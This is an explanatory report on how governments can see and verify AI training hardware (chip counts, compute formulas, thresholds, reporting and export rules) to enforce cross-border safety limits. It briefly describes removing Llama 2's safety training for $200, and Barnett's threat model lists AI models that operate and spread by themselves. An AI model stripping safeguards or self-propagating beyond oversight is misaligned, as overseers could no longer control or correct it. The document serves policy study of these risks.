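# What governments can see of AI training infrastructure, and how far that lets them enforce safety rules across borders

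## What a government would need to know about AI hardware

AI training infrastructure consists of the specialised computer chips on which companies build large AI models, and the buildings, power supply and networks that keep those chips running. Governments are interested in it because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model and send it abroad at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, a handful of firms make them, and large numbers of them need a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can therefore detect, count and withhold computing power in a way that they cannot with data or algorithms. Whether this is enough to enforce safety rules, especially on companies in other countries, depends first on what a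 government would need to know.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Other chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the US company Nvidia. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one operation on decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the H100's speed at close to 10^15 FLOP per second (a million billion). That speed is for numbers stored in 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers the chip is roughly twice as fast but less precise, so a chip's speed means little without the number format. US export rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 in either format.

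Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing, bases its conversions on how fast each chip does 8-bit arithmetic.

Technicians mount the chips in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing so much heat from so small a space requires liquid cooling inside the building and large cooling equipment outside. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected closely enough to work on one task. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses one or more clusters.

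The largest sites have grown quickly. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had the computing speed of 100,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading system of March 2025, Colossus, used 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, and that its hardware cost $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing speed of about 1.475 million H100s. Its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts.

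Companies use these sites to train AI models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. A model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the chips process huge amounts of text or other data, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Inference includes tasks such as answering a chatbot's users. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but there are billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing already went to inference. The presence of a large AI data centre therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone is training a large model there.

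### Why training has favoured large, close-knit clusters

During training, each chip handles a share of the data or of the model. The chips must exchange results before each new step can start, so one slow connection can hold up the whole group.

Messages between AI chips take longer to send when the chips are farther apart. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network for connecting more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), which often takes several neighbouring buildings. Meta's engineers found that, compared with two chips in the same rack, the delay in sending a message was 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Much of their work went into keeping the chips computing during these delays. Communication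 can also limit smaller systems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that it limited the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 4,096 chips more than the chips' raw speed did. After much tuning, the team kept about 80% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would have given.

Inference doesn't require one huge cluster. A single copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips, and its users can be far away because distance adds little delay. By Epoch AI's calculation, a signal takes around 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York. A model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words.

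A government looking for large training runs has had reason to look for large sites. Distributed training, which trains one model on clusters at several separate sites, weakens that reason to the extent that engineers can make it work.

### How to calculate the size of a training run

Regulators measure a training run by the total number of operations that go into it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a simple formula for this:

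training computation = number of chips × operations per second of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

The third term, utilisation, is necessary because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Take 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

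Lawmakers have used 10^26 FLOP as a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation (or a size of cluster) above which a legal duty applies. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under two days if all its chips worked on a single run.

The 40% figure fits the 38–43% that Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 models, cited in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), but it is far from universal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for another model in steady running, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are counted. At 18%, the run in the example would take 64 days. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the normal range, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Insiders can be wrong by as much. *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's formula to its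 developers' own models. Its estimate for the larger model, based on utilisation measured on the smaller one, was about 2.2 times as high as a flat assumption of 30% would have made it.

An outsider can still calculate a ceiling on training compute, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. For the larger Thomson model the ceiling was 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model was far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 whatever its true utilisation. The ceiling also depends on the number format. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the ceiling with the same chips.

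A government can also estimate the total from the model, without using information about the hardware. For most language models, training computation is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. The multiplier is six because processing each token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Erben and colleagues found that this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. This method is harder for a regulator to use because companies guard the size of their models and datasets more closely than the size of their clusters.

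### Five questions about the hardware

Proposals for AI safety rules vary, but four types are enough to show what information enforcement requires. A training limit forbids runs above a certain size. A testing duty requires developers of large models to test them for dangerous abilities. A licensing rule requires developers to get official permission before training. A pause temporarily stops all large training runs.

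Nobody could check a pause without knowing how many AI chips exist and who holds them, since unrecorded chips could be in use anywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. That requires monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory and finding any that are hidden. The paper reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. The 100,000 chips in the worked example are about half of one per cent of the world total.

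*Where are the clusters, and how large is each one?* Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI had identified the facilities that housed only 15% of the chips. By September 2026, its coverage had risen to an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*.

A training limit depends on this knowledge because inspectors would use it to decide which sites to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes locating the computing capacity, setting aside the facilities too small for a large run and checking the rest. By the formula, a site with 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, well beyond the two to four months that a leading training run usually lasts, so inspectors would set it aside.

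Location also determines which government can enforce its rules on a site. But the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* observes that countries treat computing capacity as a strategic asset without systematically tracking it. The OECD's 2023 pilot survey found 187 "cloud regions", the places where large providers host their rentable computers, in 39 economies. The survey recorded which types of chip were available in each region, but not how many.

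*Who is using the chips?* The user is often not the owner. Sastry and colleagues wrote that most AI development takes place on chips rented from compute providers, the companies that own them. A licence to train binds the developer, so a government that knew only the provider could not tell whether the developer had one. Outsiders often cannot identify the user either. Epoch AI says that it often does not know for sure who is using the computers, even in finished data centres that it has studied closely. The provider is the natural source for this information because it bills its customers. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring providers to identify their large customers, including who ultimately owns them and what they want the computing for.

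*What are the chips running, and how much of it?* A duty to test usually begins when a training run passes a certain size, so the government has to know that the work was training and how far it went. It cannot learn either from the hardware alone. In the worked example, a company might use 100,000 H100s for 29 days to train one model of 10^26 FLOP, but it might also spend the month serving customers or running hundreds of small experiments. Erben and colleagues therefore treat the hardware available to a customer as an upper bound on the size of any run. A pause would be even harder to check if it let companies keep operating the models they already have, because lawful inference and forbidden training could then take place on the same machines. Looking directly at the chips helps less than one might expect, because a chip receives a stream of very low-level instructions and the work may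 contain personal or commercial secrets.

*Are separate sites working together?* Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as many chips as the cluster in the example, but the sorting procedure would set each one aside as too small. If the sites can train one model together, a government cannot check a training limit by doing the calculation site by site. Published lists of data centres do not show which sites can do this. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres), whether or not a network connects them.

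### Visibility, verification and safety

Visibility means reliable knowledge of where AI chips are, who uses them and for what. Verification is more demanding, because it means checking another party's statements without having to trust that party. A satellite photograph of a new data centre gives a government some visibility even if the owner has said nothing, but then there is no statement to verify. A company's report that it ran 100,000 H100s for 29 days may be accurate and add a good deal to visibility without being verified.

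To check such a report, the government could ask for both calculations, one from the hardware and one from the model, and compare them. Erben and colleagues would regard a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, while honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They concede that the comparison would not expose fraud, since the company supplies the numbers for both and can make them agree. Records from a compute provider are better evidence, though less so when the provider and developer are closely tied or are the same firm. Inspectors who count the chips on site depend less on anyone's word, but they need permission to enter.

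A government could answer all five questions, verify every answer, and still not know whether a particular model is dangerous. Training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation. Some specialised systems perform impressively in their own field with far less computation than the leading general models use. Adjustments after the main training run can make a model less safe while adding little to the total computation. A model can also perform better because its operator allows it more computation for each answer.

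How useful it is to know about the hardware depends on the rule. A training limit or a pause restricts computation, so a government that knew enough about the hardware could in principle tell whether companies were complying. If the rule is a duty to test models, the government could learn from the hardware at most that a company had trained a model large enough to be covered. It would also have to obtain the test results and have someone competent judge whether the tests were any good.

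## Why safety rules that span countries depend on seeing the hardware

A government that wants developers at home to test their models can pass a law and take offenders to court. It has no such hold on a developer abroad, whose model could do just as much harm. The argument for watching hardware across borders starts from this gap:

1. The most dangerous AI models take a great deal of computation to train.
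2. Governments can detect, count and withhold the chips that supply it, and few firms make those chips.
3. A state will not hold its own developers back for long unless it can tell that rival states are doing the same.
4. States that want shared safety rules therefore need shared visibility of the hardware.

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for the claims about computation and chips. The claim about rivals is familiar from arms control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

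### How much computation a dangerous model needs

From 2010 to 2023, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They had reason to, because a language model's error in predicting the next word falls predictably as the computation, data and parameters that go into it increase. Researchers call these relationships "scaling laws". The one for computation is roughly a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same proportion. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that this error is not always a reliable guide to when a particular skill will appear.

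Some dangers arise with much less computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the next administration revoked, allowed for this by setting its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for general models but 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. Changing a finished model can take even less computation. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone could download. Sastry and colleagues accept that hardware controls cannot reliably reach such cases, and base their argument on the largest general-purpose models.

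### Algorithmic progress

Even for general models, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as training methods and data improve, though nobody knows the rate well. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that it fell about threefold a year for language models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined benchmark score, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement fell 60-fold.

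Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* collects published estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates differ so much partly because developers often keep their training computation secret, and partly because models soon reach the top of each benchmark's scale, which leaves few data points for fitting a trend. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate toward the low end, about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed dataset and model size.

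These differences matter a great deal to a regulator. Suppose that a model needs 100,000 H100s for a month today, and that the chips and the length of the run stay the same:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4.9 years | 39,000 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 11,000 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 1,000 |
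| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure | 7 months | 28 |

At the threefold rate, a government could keep up by lowering its threshold every year or two, but at the sixtyfold rate, less than half of one Nvidia rack would do the work of the whole cluster before most legislatures had passed a law. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a gain of about 1.3-fold a year in computation per dollar.

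Sastry and colleagues reply that the largest developers benefit from better methods too. A fixed level of ability takes less compute to reach over time, but as long as larger runs keep producing more capable models, the most capable ones will still come from a few firms with very large clusters. This reply is good if the danger comes from whichever models are ahead, but poor if the danger begins at a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, because smaller and smaller clusters will eventually be able to train a model that reaches it.

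Some of the measured progress may also be out of reach for small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues reported for 2012–2023. They could explain less than a hundredfold at small scale, and much of the rest appeared only as the runs grew. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains generally depend on scale in this way, a group with few chips benefits little from them, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from the growth of clusters. Epoch AI thinks the result is important but unproven. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusion is about runs of 10^23. They also left out better training data,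 which probably explains more of the recent gains, since models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation.

### Ability from longer running

Developers can now also make a model more capable after training. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. On some tests they matched ordinary models that had taken ten times as much computation to train. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, uses this to object to the legal thresholds in general, because they count only training computation. A developer might train a model with 10^24 FLOP and, by running it many times on each problem, match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Software that gives a model tools and a memory makes it more capable still. Ansari would keep training thresholds to pick out models for a closer look, but not as a complete system of rules.

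The hundredfold saving is an illustration, and the available measurements suggest a less favourable trade. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares test scores across models of different sizes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%. Those trained with a tenth of that computation needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which does not match these counts.) Past a certain length, running a model longer did not raise its score, and models with more training scored higher at every length. Longer running therefore weakens a training threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten, but does not make it useless. The useful length has grown over time, so the threshold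 may weaken further.

Developers can also run one model at length to write training data for the next. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss because the cost of running a standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, though public data cannot show how much companies use the method. According to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the consequences of the extra computation depend on whether it serves customers or feeds back into training. Using it to serve customers could reduce the need for power-intensive data centres, leaving less for outsiders to see.

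Barnett answers that running a model long enough to make it dangerous may itself take a large cluster, which governments would already be monitoring. Governments also could not easily switch from monitoring training to monitoring use. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell, but none was adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the most important case for enforcing rules across borders.

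### Chips as a point of control

The owner of a chip can cut off a customer's access to it. Algorithms can't be controlled this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are also easier to count than talent, the other scarce ingredient of AI, and their production is highly concentrated. In 2020 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Nvidia has designed more than 90% of the GPUs in data centres.

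The concentration of chip production helps more with tracking future chips than those already sold, some of which were smuggled and can't be traced through official records. Barnett judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier, because a new chip-making process has historically taken decades to mature. This advantage may not last, because export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the technical checks a treaty would need most are also the least developed. Engineers might need up to four years to build them into chips and four more to get enough of those chips into use, and by then production may be less concentrated.

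Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks chips are the wrong thing to govern because AI is not separate from the rest of computing. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as an outgrowth of computing devices, networks, data and software that have developed together since the 1940s. In his view, governing AI would therefore require overseeing nearly all computing. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he sorts the demands of five proposals for governing AI under those four headings and concludes that together they amount to "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead.

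This goes too far as a description of today's hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the advanced chips made in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could monitor all of them without monitoring phones or office computers. Sastry and colleagues also doubt that rules about use would be enough for the worst risks, because regulators would miss many of the places where people run a model, and the design for a new pathogen could spread far beyond where a model produced it. Someone who expects AI to cause only harms that courts can put right afterwards has less reason to accept this, and much of the disagreement with Mueller is about whether that expectation is right.

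Mueller's objection gets stronger as thresholds fall. Barnett's proposals include interviewing AI researchers regularly and asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests distributed training. Sastry and colleagues concede that consumer hardware may become harder to separate from AI hardware, since someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming GPUs. A system that began with a few hundred data centres could end up much closer to what Mueller describes.

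### Whether states would accept the checks

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and promised research into the systems a credible pause would need. Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, replied that such research addresses the easier problem. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that the leading powers would not trust one another to stop, would not want foreigners inspecting their best hardware and software, and would have strong reasons to cheat. It also argues that even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, the others could not force it to comply. The group had earlier tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that governments knew what was needed but would not commit to it.

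Recent politics gives this view some support. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Trump administration has new worries about AI but still finds a global pause unacceptable, and it prefers deals with individual partners to joint decisions by all countries.

Barnett's counterexample is the START nuclear treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals will open sensitive sites when they want an agreement badly enough, but not that they will come to want one for AI. AI data centers also hold private companies' trade secrets and serve paying customers, which missile bases did not. Visibility is better understood as a condition for shared limits than as a cause of them. Two governments that both wanted a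 limit would still need a way to check on each other, and building one would take time.

### Why checking after training may be too late

Barnett explains why governments may not be able to wait until a model proves dangerous and then take it out of use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, as well as versions saved partway through. Even a state that deleted every copy would have no way to prove to others that it had done so.

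Operating a model for millions of customers still takes thousands of chips, so large commercial services would remain visible. But some uses don't require customers. Barnett is most concerned about a model that can do AI research, because its owner could use it to find better training methods without any large training run. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters to contain such a model, and preventing its training would cost them far less.

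### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* is about what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. It assumes a regime in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, where hardware checks confirm that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. States also track new chips from the factory to those data centres and restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on general capabilities or distributed training. Each state does all this at home and lets the others verify it. People can still use existing models, as long as none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

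Barnett describes fifteen developments that could defeat this regime, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Group | Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips become too scattered to track; governments lose track of new production | Difficult to reverse |
| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods appear, including longer running | Almost impossible to reverse |
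| Thresholds | Distributed training advances; research restrictions fail | Difficult to reverse |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can operate and spread by itself | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of world power changes | Difficult to reverse |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; penalties are not credible | Reversible |

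The Internet Governance Project regards states' refusal to accept inspection as the decisive obstacle. Barnett thinks this refusal could change, whereas knowledge of better algorithms and copies of a dangerous model would remain. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they have agreed on any limit. This recommendation depends on Barnett's view that the first steps would cost relatively little. The ratings are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements. Barnett also says that nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return lie, so it is hard to know how quickly the window is closing.

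The paper also concedes that governments have less use for these hardware checks if they will settle for considerably less assurance. Barnett's two examples are rules that rely mainly on legal liability and rules under which companies report the results of their own safety procedures. To award damages, a court needs to know what a model did, but it doesn't need a count of the world's chips. Most existing law is closer to these examples. Ansari found that the EU's rules, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on companies' own figures for training computation, with no independent technical check. But even a duty to test models would require the hardware checks if the states involved insisted on high confidence that nobody was training a model in secret.

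### The case against wide monitoring

Sastry and colleagues advocate using hardware for governance, but they also describe its dangers at length. People now conduct much of their work, politics and private lives through computers, so records of who computes what can reveal a lot about them. A report on a company's training run exposes few individuals, but monitoring the questions people put to a model would, as Ansari observes, expose many. Each extension of monitoring from training to use therefore reduces privacy further.

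Companies have secrets to protect as well. A developer that hides how much computation went into its main model also keeps competitors and rival states from learning how much they would have to spend to match it. In some companies only a few employees know such details. Cloud companies are similarly discreet about the location and capacity of their data centres. A regulator that gathered all this in one database would create an obvious target for spies.

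Monitoring would also give power to those who run it. One scheme would build chips that cannot start a large training run until several parties have approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This could stop a reckless developer, but it would also let any one of the parties block useful work. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent instead, which would keep the chips in large, trackable data centres and make everyone else more dependent on the companies that own the chips. The Internet Governance Project fears that security agencies will gain most, and recalls that the US government classified encryption as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians.

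Sastry and colleagues propose that governments exempt small-scale computing and collect as little information as possible, ideally just a signal of whether a computation complied. They would also reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and review the thresholds at least once a year. The exemption is the most important safeguard, because it protects ordinary users and answers much of Mueller's objection. An exemption up to 10^26 FLOP is generous, since a run of that size would have cost at least $100 million in rented computing in early 2024. By contrast, the agreement that MIRI's governance team proposes would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval above 10^22. Ten H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^22 FLOP in 29 days.

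## What companies must report, and what those reports leave out

The easiest way for a government to learn about AI hardware is to ask the companies. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and a compute provider knows who is paying. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have created several reporting duties since 2023, but most concern how developers test their models, what risks they foresee and what has gone wrong. Few require anyone to tell a government where a cluster is or how many chips it holds. The only American measure that required this of every owner of a large cluster lasted less than 15 months.

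### The cluster reports of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the US government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about current and planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their safety tests, and how they protected the model weights. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they had no plans to train a model on it.

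The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. It did not specify a number format, and reaching that maximum takes 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers (the cluster in the earlier worked example) but 50,000 with 8-bit numbers.

That threshold is high enough that a site with 40,000 H100s falls below it in either format. Yet at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, such a site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 72 days, well within the usual length of a leading run. The developer would have had to report the run even though the site's owner would not have had to report the cluster. Because the threshold applied to a "single data centre", it also left out smaller sites working together.

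In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed turning these duties into a quarterly report. It estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, so the burden on industry would have been small. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies' answers were confidential, and outsiders cannot tell how complete they were.

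### Laws that count operations but not chips

The EU's AI Act has the lowest reporting threshold of the laws now in force. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about three days, under the Commission's guidelines developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, with an error of up to 30% allowed.

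Developers must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request at any time. It covers the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, but need not include the address of a data centre or an inventory of chips. An official could estimate the size of the cluster from the computation and training time. For the earlier example of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, the normal range of utilisation implies between 67,000 and 200,000 H100s or their equivalent. The official would still not know where the cluster was or who else used it.

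The EU AI Act applies to developers anywhere if they put a model on the EU market. This gives the Commission some information about training in the United States and China, which a law covering only European developers would not provide. But a foreign developer can avoid reporting by keeping its model off the EU market, and the Act exempts models built exclusively for military use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law uses computation only to decide who is covered. A developer does not have to publish the size of its training runs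 or clusters, and it determines for itself whether it has passed the threshold. The law protects employees who report dangers to the authorities, so the state has some chance of learning about false statements.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The state will learn who the large developers are, but the act does not require them to disclose clusters or chip holdings. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who can see a company's accounts could compare a claimed training run with the company's computing bills. Whether auditors do this will depend on how they interpret their task, since the state laws cover safety practices,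 not hardware.

### What data centres report about energy

European governments get more information about buildings from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which is unrelated to AI safety. The operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must submit an annual report to a European database, including the site's location, owner, operator, installed power, and energy and water use.

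The 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is very low for AI. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that ratio, 500 kilowatts supports about 330 chips, so any cluster large enough to matter for a training limit is legally required to report, unless its site is used exclusively for defence and civil protection.

The reports do not separate AI chips from other computers, so a bank's servers and a training cluster with the same power supply look much alike in the database. Readers cannot tell from an annual energy total whether a company ran one large training job in March or served customers all year. The Commission and national governments must keep the figures for individual sites confidential and publish only totals, so researchers cannot use the reports to find sites missing from public lists.

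### Who is renting the chips

Compute providers could tell a government who is using rented chips, but for a long time American export law gave them little reason to find out. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company that could not lawfully import an advanced chip could often rent access to one abroad.

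The proposed remedy was know-your-customer checks, which require a provider to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, mainly to catch hackers. Executive Order 14110 extended the idea to AI. In January 2024, the department proposed rules to carry out both orders. Providers would have had to record foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, identify their ultimate owners, and report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

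A proposed US rule would have given a government, for the first time, routine reports on who was training large models on rented chips, though the reports would not have covered American customers. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports.

A Californian version, in SB 1047, also failed when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. When a customer bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to ask who the customer was and why they needed it. This duty would have applied to American customers as well. SB 53, which the legislature passed a year later, has no similar requirement.

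Without a general rule, BIS has relied on guidance to exporters. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the checks that BIS published in May 2025. A seller should be suspicious if it cannot find out where the customer's parent company is headquartered, if the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips, or if a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. The check on power and cooling can help detect diversion, because a buyer who has nowhere to run the chips probably means to send them somewhere else.

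BIS also advises extra scrutiny for data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. At Colossus's power use per chip, that is about 6,700 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a site would need 14 months to reach 10^26 FLOP but six weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The guidance therefore covers much smaller sites than the 2023 cluster reports did.

However, guidance of this kind produces few reports. The seller does the checking and keeps the results, and the government usually sees them only when it investigates. The guidance gets its influence from the penalties for violations. In US export law, "knowledge" of a violation includes awareness that one is highly probable, and Morgan Lewis cites a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty on that basis. Morgan Lewis advises data centres not to rely on a customer's signed assurance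 when other facts contradict it. It adds that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export rules apply to them, so even a signed assurance may be hard to get.

Some of these checks are now binding. Since January 2025, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule has required companies that make and package advanced chips to check their customers and file reports, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A November 2026 BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

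### Chips in exchange for inspection

A government that controls the supply of chips can ask buyers for much more than one that only passes a reporting law, because the buyers want the chips. The United States tried this with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that opened validated end user status to data centres in specified countries. Once BIS has vetted a foreign company for this status, the company can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

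Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that four US agencies would vet an applicant's compliance record, relationships with American and foreign companies, technology plans and willingness to accept on-site checks by US officials. Unlike the other duties discussed here, this process also required the applicant's own government to give assurances to the Commerce and State Departments.

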